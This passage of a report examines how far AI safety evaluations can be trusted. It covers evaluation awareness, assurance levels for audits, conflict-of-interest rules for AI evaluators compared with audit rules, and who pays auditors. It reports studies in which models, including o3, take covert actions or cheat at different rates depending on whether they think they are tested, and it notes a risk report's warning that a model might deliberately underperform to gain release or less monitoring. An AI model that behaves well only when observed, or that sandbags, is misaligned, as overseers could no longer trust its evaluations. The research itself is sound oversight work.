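A model's ability to recognise a test also does not show that it acts on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 openly available models, most of them small. Twenty-four could tell tests from real use better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. The researchers measured awareness in several ways, including whether a change of framing altered the model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Only one of the 15 correlations between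 these measures was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in real use. If a developer reports such a score, it gives readers little help in deciding how much to discount the developer's test results.

### What recognition does to behaviour

To measure the effect itself, researchers have to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's written reasoning. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

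More testing could largely overcome the effect these figures describe. If runs are independent, an evaluator needs 11 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one covert action when the rate is 24.2%, and 22 when it is 13.2%. Awareness doubles the number of runs needed but leaves the test usable. More runs would not help with a model that recognised every test and never misbehaved in one.

Some recent models may be more sensitive to being told that their behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a chance to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

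Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a model heeded warnings it met during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

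The likely reason is that the models misunderstood what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose did make a difference, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered their scores. The test cases were only approximately matched with real ones, as Infobae notes, and six models from one company are a small sample.

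A model's awareness that it is being tested can produce false alarms as well as misses, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its score. She needs to know the size and direction of the effect for the model she is testing.

Developers do not always estimate how a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share was 43%, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader would not know whether to adjust the results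 up or down.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect whether it is aware of being tested, because it may not write this down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found stated awareness in 0.8% of cases and unstated awareness in 6.5%. Apollo concludes that evaluators without access to a model's internals should assume that awareness is always present and affects every result. Apollo would itself receive the deeper access it recommends, but it has also acted on its doubts to its own disadvantage. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post about the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that Apollo gave the model's strong awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

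### Redwood's critique and stated confidence

Redwood Research argues that present assessments do not strongly support claims that AI models are reliable. OpenAI gives o3 and Redwood's work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its two examples of test awareness influencing the results of alignment evaluations. Citing Anthropic's system card, Li and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 went from stating that it was being tested in 20% of cases to 80% during training. If a model's test scores improve over the same period, it may have become better behaved or better at recognising when to behave well. Both would produce the same scores, so the scores alone are weak evidence that training has made the model reliable.

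In the figures used above, passing a test that detects a dangerous tendency 40% of the time still lowers the probability of that tendency from 10% to 6.3%. A clean result is therefore some evidence of safety, and the critique does not show that the models are unreliable. But a long list of passed tests does not justify the confidence a reader might take from it, particularly if the tests resemble each other.

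Anthropic partly accepts this. In 2025 it described the science of alignment evaluations as "new and far from mature". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic responds by making tests more realistic and keeping several parallel lines of argument. This is the right remedy for a shared blind spot, provided the arguments do not all depend on how the model behaves when observed.

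The August Risk Report concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", without giving a number. One reader might take this to mean 5% and another 0.1%, so they could reach different decisions about the same model. METR gave readers more information when it published both a central and an upper estimate of the speed-up in research at Anthropic, and when it listed what its Hugging Face investigation could not rule out. Readers need to know about such doubts to decide how far to discount a conclusion.

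### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. At higher levels, the auditor has more access to the company and relies less on trust.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of tests through the model's ordinary interface, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems |
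| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with partial access to the model's internals; the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
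| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | That long-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

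An AAL-1 auditor could report on the one clean test out of five without learning that the other four existed. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and reads its testing logs, so they have a chance of catching cherry-picked results. Auditors at both levels are better at finding mistakes and carelessness than deliberate deception.

Auditors working at the lower levels may also draw a sound conclusion about the wrong model. A developer runs many models at once, including early versions, internal research models and versions made for particular customers. An auditor might correctly find that the main public product is well controlled but not examine an internal model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, and it is one reason they want audits to cover the whole company.

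In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out a large undisclosed training run, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for the developer's computing power, which is technically difficult to do well. The auditor also needs training records that the company cannot forge, automatic monitoring of how every model behaves and changes, and funding from a source other than the company. For AAL-4, auditors would have to verify the chips themselves, sometimes by destroying samples to look for tampering, and would probably need a government's involvement. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, and marked both dates as uncertain.

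Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with the verification of arms treaties, in which each side must be able to rely on the result even if the other is trying to cheat. But they are mainly concerned with cheating by the company. An auditor should look for models that underperform on purpose at AAL-2 and study the models' internals in depth at AAL-3, yet they list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. An auditor could therefore prove that a developer had run all ten tests honestly and published every result, and the probability of a dangerous tendency would still be 5.3% if the tests had the 50% chance of a shared blind spot.

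## Independence rules for auditors and for AI evaluators

Outsiders can learn little from even a well-designed test if the person reporting the result would lose money by reporting a bad result. Auditors have detailed rules about such conflicts of interest, which many countries base on the Code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), the same code that requires accountants to have an inquiring mind. AI evaluators have had their own standard only since December 2025.

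### Independence of mind and in appearance

The Code separately requires independence of mind, which is freedom from bias, and independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that would look suspicious to an informed outsider. This imagined outsider knows enough to weigh the facts but need not be an accountant.

Suppose the partner in charge of the pump maker's audit owns $500 of its shares. The sum is probably too small to sway her, so she may well be independent in mind. A bank that relies on her report cannot check her state of mind, but it can ask whether she owns shares. Now suppose another partner owns no shares but has come to admire the finance director and believes whatever she tells him. He appears independent but is not, and rules about shares and jobs do not address his bias, so the profession has to rely on the duty of scepticism.

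The appearance of independence matters even more in AI evaluation than in auditing, because readers have fewer chances to find out later that an evaluator was wrong. If the pump maker's customers never pay, the bank will eventually notice, but a reader of a report on a developer's internal model may never be able to use the model.

### Threats and safeguards

The Code names five kinds of threat to auditors' independence. It asks auditors to identify any they face, judge how serious each one is, and deal with those that an informed outsider would find unacceptable.

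An auditor faces a self-interest threat if she stands to gain or lose from the result, for instance because she owns shares in the client or hopes for a job there. A self-review threat arises when she has to check her own work or her firm's. If her firm had designed the client's stock records, she might be slow to find fault with them. An advocacy threat arises when she has promoted the client's position so far that she can no longer be objective about it, perhaps by arguing its side of a tax dispute in court. A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship that makes her too sympathetic. An intimidation threat comes from real or perceived pressure, such as a hint that the client will look for another auditor.

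All five threats to independence can affect AI evaluators. An evaluator might own shares in the developer, test a safeguard she helped design, have spoken for the developer at a hearing on new legislation, or have friends among its engineers. The developer might also have power over what she publishes. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of part of its August Risk Report, though METR did not change any of its conclusions.

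Suppose the manager on the pump maker's audit learns that her brother is about to become the company's credit controller, the person who estimates how many customers will fail to pay. Her firm has to consider how close the two are, what he does at the company and what she does on the audit. If he drove a delivery van, the firm might reasonably do nothing. But he will produce one of the figures she checks, so the firm has to act. It can remove the threat by moving her to another audit, or apply a safeguard, such as giving the work on customer debts to a colleague who does not report to her. If nothing would reduce a threat far enough, the firm must decline the audit or resign from it.

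This method can deal with situations that nobody foresaw when writing the Code. Its weakness is that the firm judges threats to its own independence and loses a fee if it decides no safeguard is enough. For the most common threats, the Code and national regulators therefore leave less to the firm's judgement.

### Fixed limits for auditors

Under the Code, neither the audit firm nor anyone on the audit team may hold a direct financial interest in the client, however small. The ban also covers team members' spouses and dependants, and other partners in the lead partner's office. An indirect interest, such as a holding through an investment fund that the auditor does not control, breaks the rule only if it is material. The partner with $500 of pump company shares would have to sell them or leave the audit, even if everyone agreed that the shares had not influenced her.

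Further rules limit what else the firm can sell. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from providing nine kinds of service to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. Since December 2022, the Code has banned firms from providing any service that might create a self-review threat if the client is a public interest entity, a category made up mainly of listed companies, banks and insurers.

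The Code also limits how much of a firm's income can come from one client. For a public interest entity, the threshold is 15% of the firm's total fees. Suppose the pump maker has listed its shares and pays $360,000 a year to a small firm with total fees of $2 million, or 18%. After two such years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant before it issues its opinion would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence. After five, it must give up the audit unless there is a compelling public interest reason to continue. For other clients, the threshold is 30%, over five years. Auditors may not accept an audit fee of any size that depends on the result.

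Time limits are meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with a client. The lead partner on the audit of a public interest entity may serve for seven years in total and must then stay off that audit for five. The SEC allows only five years before a five-year break. The audit firm can usually stay, but the European Union requires most public interest entities to change firms, normally after ten years.

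Auditors who want to work for a client face restrictions too. Under the Code, if a senior audit partner takes an influential position at a client that is a public interest entity, the firm's independence is compromised unless the client has first published accounts covering at least 12 months that the partner did not help to audit. US rules generally require audit team members to wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. If they do not wait, their old firm can no longer audit the company, so the firm has a strong reason to watch for such moves.

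Fixed limits are easier to enforce than rules that require judgement, but people still break them. In January 2000 the SEC published a consultant's report that counted 8,064 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Nearly half of the firm's US partners had reported at least one breach of their own, many involving investments connected with clients. A professional body therefore cannot assume that people will follow a rule just because it is clear. The breaches do not show that the audits were wrong, and some partners may have lost track of which companies the firm audited.

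### What AEF-1 requires

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI among the other founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

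AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations and does not certify the evaluator's organisation. Much of it concerns working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises as sufficient technical access, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. At a minimum, evaluators must be able to send the model questions they choose.

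The provisions on conflicts of interest begin by requiring, in Section 2.2, that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this wording in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a detailed attack on the standard. A developer that appointed most of an evaluator's board would presumably breach this requirement.

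Section 2.4 sets a general disclosure requirement: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Of the more specific provisions that follow, the third, on equity, requires the evaluator to disclose any stake that a competitor of the tested developer holds in the evaluator. The fifth requires disclosure of whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". This item also appears in a checklist at the end of the standard, which evaluators can complete and publish with their reports, as METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026.

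Nine months later, in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asked frontier developers to use evaluators that accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. It also asked that developers not own or govern these evaluators, or do other significant business with them. The condition on other business resembles the audit rules on other services, but the evaluator and developer would have to decide what counts as significant. The letter names AEF-1 as one example of terms that the industry could standardise and enforce.

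The table compares the audit rules with AEF-1 and, where marked, the letter.

| Subject | Auditors of listed companies | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the company examined | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Ownership | No direct shareholding of any size by the firm, the audit team or their spouses and dependants | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator |
| Other business | Specific services banned, as well as any that might create a self-review threat | No other significant commercial business (letter) |
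| Payment | No fee that depends on the result; limits on income from one client | No payment or reward contingent on findings (letter) |
| Present employment | Not allowed on the audit team | Question about current work for the developer or a direct competitor |
| Past employment | Not allowed on the team after an influential post during the period audited; otherwise the firm judges the threat | Outside the employment question |
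| Talks about a job | Staff must tell their firm, which can take them off the audit | Outside the employment question |
| Brother's or sister's shares | The firm judges the threat | No specific question in the checklist |

The two columns differ most in the period they apply to. An auditor must be independent during the audit and throughout the period that the accounts cover. For the pump maker's 2026 accounts, that means from 1 January 2026, even if the company appointed its auditor in June. The employment question in AEF-1 covers only the time of the evaluation.

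### Past and future employment

Bak-Coleman objects most strongly to this question about employment. An evaluator could have left the developer last month, or have a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer no. He points out that competing-interest policies elsewhere almost always cover some past period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

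Bak-Coleman's examples include Tom Cunningham and Luke Hewitt. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and is credited in METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show this recent employment. Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of persuasion by AI, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating how models, including GPT-4o, behave towards people with mental health problems.

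Neither case shows that anybody reached a biased conclusion, and the audit method would treat them differently. Hewitt's case raises a possible self-review threat, because he had contributed to the developer's account of the same model. The threat is smaller if the Transluce report did not rely on his earlier work, and persuasion and mental health are different subjects. For Cunningham, METR would need to ask what he did at OpenAI, whether the report assessed any of that work, and whether he still had a financial interest in the company. A former employee may also have a grudge, which could bias the findings against the company.

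The third example is METR's assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, because the checklist question did not cover job talks. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have disclosed them anyway.

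This makes the example weak evidence of concealment, but it supports his criticism of the checklist. The assessment mattered to investors as well as safety researchers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it came out as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, so a job at Anthropic was one of the few ways an evaluator on the team could have gained financially from the company's goodwill.

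An audit firm would have had to do more than disclose the talks. The Code requires firms to have a policy that audit staff report employment negotiations with a client as soon as they begin. The firm then judges the threat and can take the person off the audit or have someone else review her important judgements. If an evaluator had written half a report when the talks began, a colleague with no such job prospects could recheck the passages most favourable to the developer. Readers would then know about both the problem and how the evaluator had dealt with it.

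AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover all three cases. Bak-Coleman argues only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch them, though some of his language suggests a broader claim. The general duty leaves evaluators to decide which of their own ties are relevant, and an honest person can easily overlook a consulting contract that ended a year ago. A few more questions would fix this, such as whether anyone on the team has worked for the developer in the past four years or has discussed a job with it since the evaluation began.

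### Competitors, relatives and friends

Section 2.2 forbids developers from controlling the evaluators that test their models. Bak-Coleman notes that it does not mention control by competitors, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI's models without breaching the section, and vice versa.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models. In November OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, in a $50 million funding round. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the arrangement. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

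An investor in one funding round does not normally control the company, so Anthropic may have influence over Goodfire at most. Goodfire might want to please Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but it also has reason to please OpenAI, which chose it for the work. These motives would not necessarily cancel out, because Goodfire could be harsh about a weakness that makes Anthropic look better by comparison and gentle about one that both companies share.

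The audit rules offer no clear model for ties to competitors. The Code does not flatly ban owning shares in a client's competitor, and large audit firms routinely audit companies that compete with each other. Auditors would have to treat a substantial interest in a competitor as a possible threat to their independence and judge it case by case. Bak-Coleman takes his comparison from medicine instead. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one discussed in their guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

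Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves a developer and gives his shares to his sister, who still works there. During the evaluation she offers him a job. Their father has invested in the developer, and his charity funds the evaluator's organisation. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. The combination is far-fetched, but each tie is ordinary enough. An auditor whose sister held shares in a company would not automatically have to leave the team, but the firm would have to consider whether the auditor could still judge the company fairly. With all the ties in Bak-Coleman's example, it would surely decide that the auditor could not.

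Friendship is harder to regulate, and it is more common in a small field. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI developers. SE Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

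The Code allows an auditor to have friends at a client, but requires the firm to consider how close the relationship is and how much influence both people have over the matter under audit. Under the same test, an evaluator who lives with the head of a developer's alignment team should not assess that team's work, but one who sometimes has lunch with an engineer in the sales department probably could. The cumulative effect of many friendships is harder to address. If most of an evaluator's staff know most of a developer's safety staff, no single friendship looks serious, and replacing one team member with another changes little.

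Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also notes that the Forum's members share board members, advisers and sources of funding. For instance, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. When METR and Transluce agree, readers should therefore not treat them as two wholly separate opinions, though these ties do not make either organisation dependent on a developer.

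### The hope of being invited back

Even an evaluator who has no shares in the developer, no relatives working there and no interest in a job there usually wants to evaluate its next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the influence this gives the developer. Adan and colleagues draw on work by Meredith Whittaker to describe the same mechanism, in which researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure face unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access.

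Disclosure is of little use here because nearly every evaluator would have to make the same declaration, so it would not help readers decide which reports to trust. An evaluator also cannot remove the threat by leaving one project, because the hope concerns all later projects.

Auditors also want to keep their clients, but a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to appoint another. A developer that admits outside evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of its work. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including funding that would continue after such a dispute. Whether an evaluator has that protection depends on who pays it and who can end its access.

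Adan and colleagues found a similar limit on how much independence evaluators gain by controlling their own methods in a study of 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed the tests were never more than partly independent when other organisations controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. The sample is small and mostly concerns dependence on suppliers of these resources rather than pressure from a developer under test. It still suggests that an evaluator could pass every check on personal ties and be unable to continue work that a supplier disliked.

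### Replies to the criticism

After Bak-Coleman published his first article on 28 November, people involved in the Forum's work contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence of the Forum's independence. He published his criticisms of the standard on 3 December.

METR has a conflict-of-interest policy in addition to AEF-1. METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and it commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. This resembles the Code's threats and safeguards in form, and the disclosure about job talks is some evidence that METR follows its policy. Unlike an audit firm, METR has no outside inspector to check whether it missed a conflict or judged one too leniently.

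Bak-Coleman's objection to the length of AEF-1 is weaker. He compares its roughly 19 pages with the one page or so of a widely used conflict-of-interest policy for medical journals, but AEF-1 also covers access, computing power and methods. He also observes that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI. This is a stronger criticism, because other professions settled some of the same questions long ago.

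### Would strict rules leave enough evaluators?

The people best able to judge a frontier developer's work have often worked for one. Some may still own shares in that company, which they may be unable to sell if it is private. A rule as strict as the ban on auditors owning shares in their clients could therefore exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators. This is the best argument for AEF-1's reliance on disclosure.

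Suppose 40 people in the world can judge whether a developer's training methods might have given a model hidden aims. Ten own shares in developer A and another ten own shares in developer B. Of the 20 without shares, four left A within the past year and four left B. If evaluators had to exclude anyone who owned shares in a frontier developer or had left one within the past year, 12 people would remain. Five developers that each wanted four such specialists inside the company would need 20 in total.

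A rule that covered only ties to the developer under evaluation would exclude far fewer people. For A, it would exclude ten shareholders and four recent leavers, and keep 26 people. But those 26 would include the ten who own shares in B, who might profit if A did badly. Excluding them too would leave 16. In this example, most of the strict rule's exclusions come from shares in competitors, and the audit rules have no general ban on owning those.

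A larger stake is also more worrying. A former employee with $2 million in A's shares would lose $100,000 if her report lowered their value by 5%, and few people could be certain that this had no effect on how they read an ambiguous transcript. With $500 of shares she would lose $25, and disclosure would probably be enough. Audit rules ban both holdings because a ban on any amount is simple to apply and most auditors can easily invest elsewhere. Some evaluators, however, hold shares they cannot sell.

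That obstacle may become less important. When NDTV reported on METR's assessment, Anthropic planned to list its shares later in November. Existing shareholders often have to wait some months after a listing to sell, but evaluators could eventually sell their shares and comply with an audit-style ban. The argument for an exemption would then apply mainly to evaluators with shares in developers that remain private, and to former staff whose employment contracts still restrict sales.

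Not every part of an evaluation needs a former insider. Somebody has to check whether a set of transcripts is complete, whether a safeguard covers every route to the model, and whether the published claim matches the test results. An experienced auditor or a statistician from another field could do much of this. The shortage is most severe for judgements about training and alignment, so the case for exceptions is strongest there.

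Even there, the cardiologists' rule offers an alternative to excluding people completely. A shareholder could explain how a training process works, suggest tests and point out mistakes in a draft, while colleagues without a stake decided what the results meant and wrote the conclusion. This would keep her knowledge available and reduce her influence over the outcome, but not remove it, because colleagues who depend on her explanation may also follow her opinion. The evaluator should tell readers which team members had a conflict and which parts of the work they took part in.

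In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose going further than AEF-1, with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI developers and auditors, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Where one organisation lacks the necessary experts, they suggest subcontracting or a consortium, which could also help an evaluator replace a specialist who has a conflict of interest.

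An expert who joins an evaluator from a developer can be kept off work on her former employer during a cooling-off period and still evaluate other developers. A cooling-off period for people leaving an evaluator may deter them from joining at all. A young researcher who might later want a job at Anthropic could refuse to join METR if it meant a year's wait. Audit firms can impose such a delay because a client is one possible employer among thousands, whereas a specialist in frontier AI may have only a handful. Evaluators could limit the rule to staff who wrote or approved conclusions about the developer they are leaving to join, as the Code limits its rule to senior partners who take influential jobs.

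Two measures would exclude almost no experts. The Forum could add a look-back period to the employment question, following *PNAS*, which asks authors to disclose recent interests without banning them from publishing. It could also require evaluators to report job discussions with developers immediately and to have a colleague without a conflict review the work. An evaluator unwilling to disclose an approach from a developer would be a poor choice to assess that developer, even if few others have her expertise.

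## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with no personal ties to a developer may still depend on it for the next fee, just as auditors may depend on the companies they audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that companies hired their own auditors in every market they knew of. Their randomised trial of an alternative, on factories in western India, is the strongest evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor.

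### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the old system each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure its pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

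These safeguards did not work. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors were not taking all the samples.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 on the old one. They assigned each plant in the new system a random auditor, whom it had to accept. A central pool raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year,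 the fee also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just, but the back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal in the old system and roughly 5% in the new one, a drop of about 80%.

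About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off electricity when a plant was slightly over a limit, but it did one or the other in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

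Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial cannot show which part of it worked. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This hints that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised that change, and something else might have caused the jump. They can rule out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one.

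Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Without random assignment, plants would still look for lenient auditors, even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

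### Bias in people who try to be honest

A Gujarat auditor who reported a reading without taking a sample knew that the reading was false. Auditors who want to be accurate can also lean towards whoever hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four firm five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those assigned to the investor 21%. The results differed even though no real client was involved and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which should have made participants wary of bias.

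In a second experiment, members of the public negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. After advising their side, the advisers wrote down privately what they thought the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers had received a flat fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

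These results are a reason not to expect too much of a flat fee. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction" because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, asking evaluators whether they feel pressured will not reveal much.

The Gujarat auditors may have improved because the trial changed more than their pay. The plant no longer chose them, and someone else could check their readings by measuring the same chimney a week later. The advisers in the experiment were assigned to help one side and were estimating something uncertain. An AI evaluator's count of how often a classifier blocks a request can be checked much like a chimney reading. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception is a less certain judgement, more like valuing a company, so paying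 the evaluator from a central pool would probably do less to improve her accuracy.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds to see whether it mattered who paid. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

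Jiang and colleagues estimate the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower an issuer's interest rate by around 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. General optimism about the economy would not produce that pattern, and Moody's ratings of the same bonds also control for it.

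A higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to a better flow of private information under a contract with the issuer. S&P could have learned more about all its clients while also going easier on the most valuable ones. A developer might likewise tell an evaluator it hired more than it would tell one hired by someone else. If a central fund hired evaluators instead, they would need firm rights of access to make up for the lost information.

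### Reputation and liability

The main defence of letting clients pay is that an auditor who loses its reputation also loses its clients. Suppose an audit firm has 200 clients that each pay $500,000 a year, and it would lose one of them by reporting honestly. A false report would keep that client, but the firm would lose all $100 million of its annual fees if anyone found out. Lying is therefore profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5%. Investors may also sue an auditor whose negligence has cost them money, which further reduces the incentive to lie.

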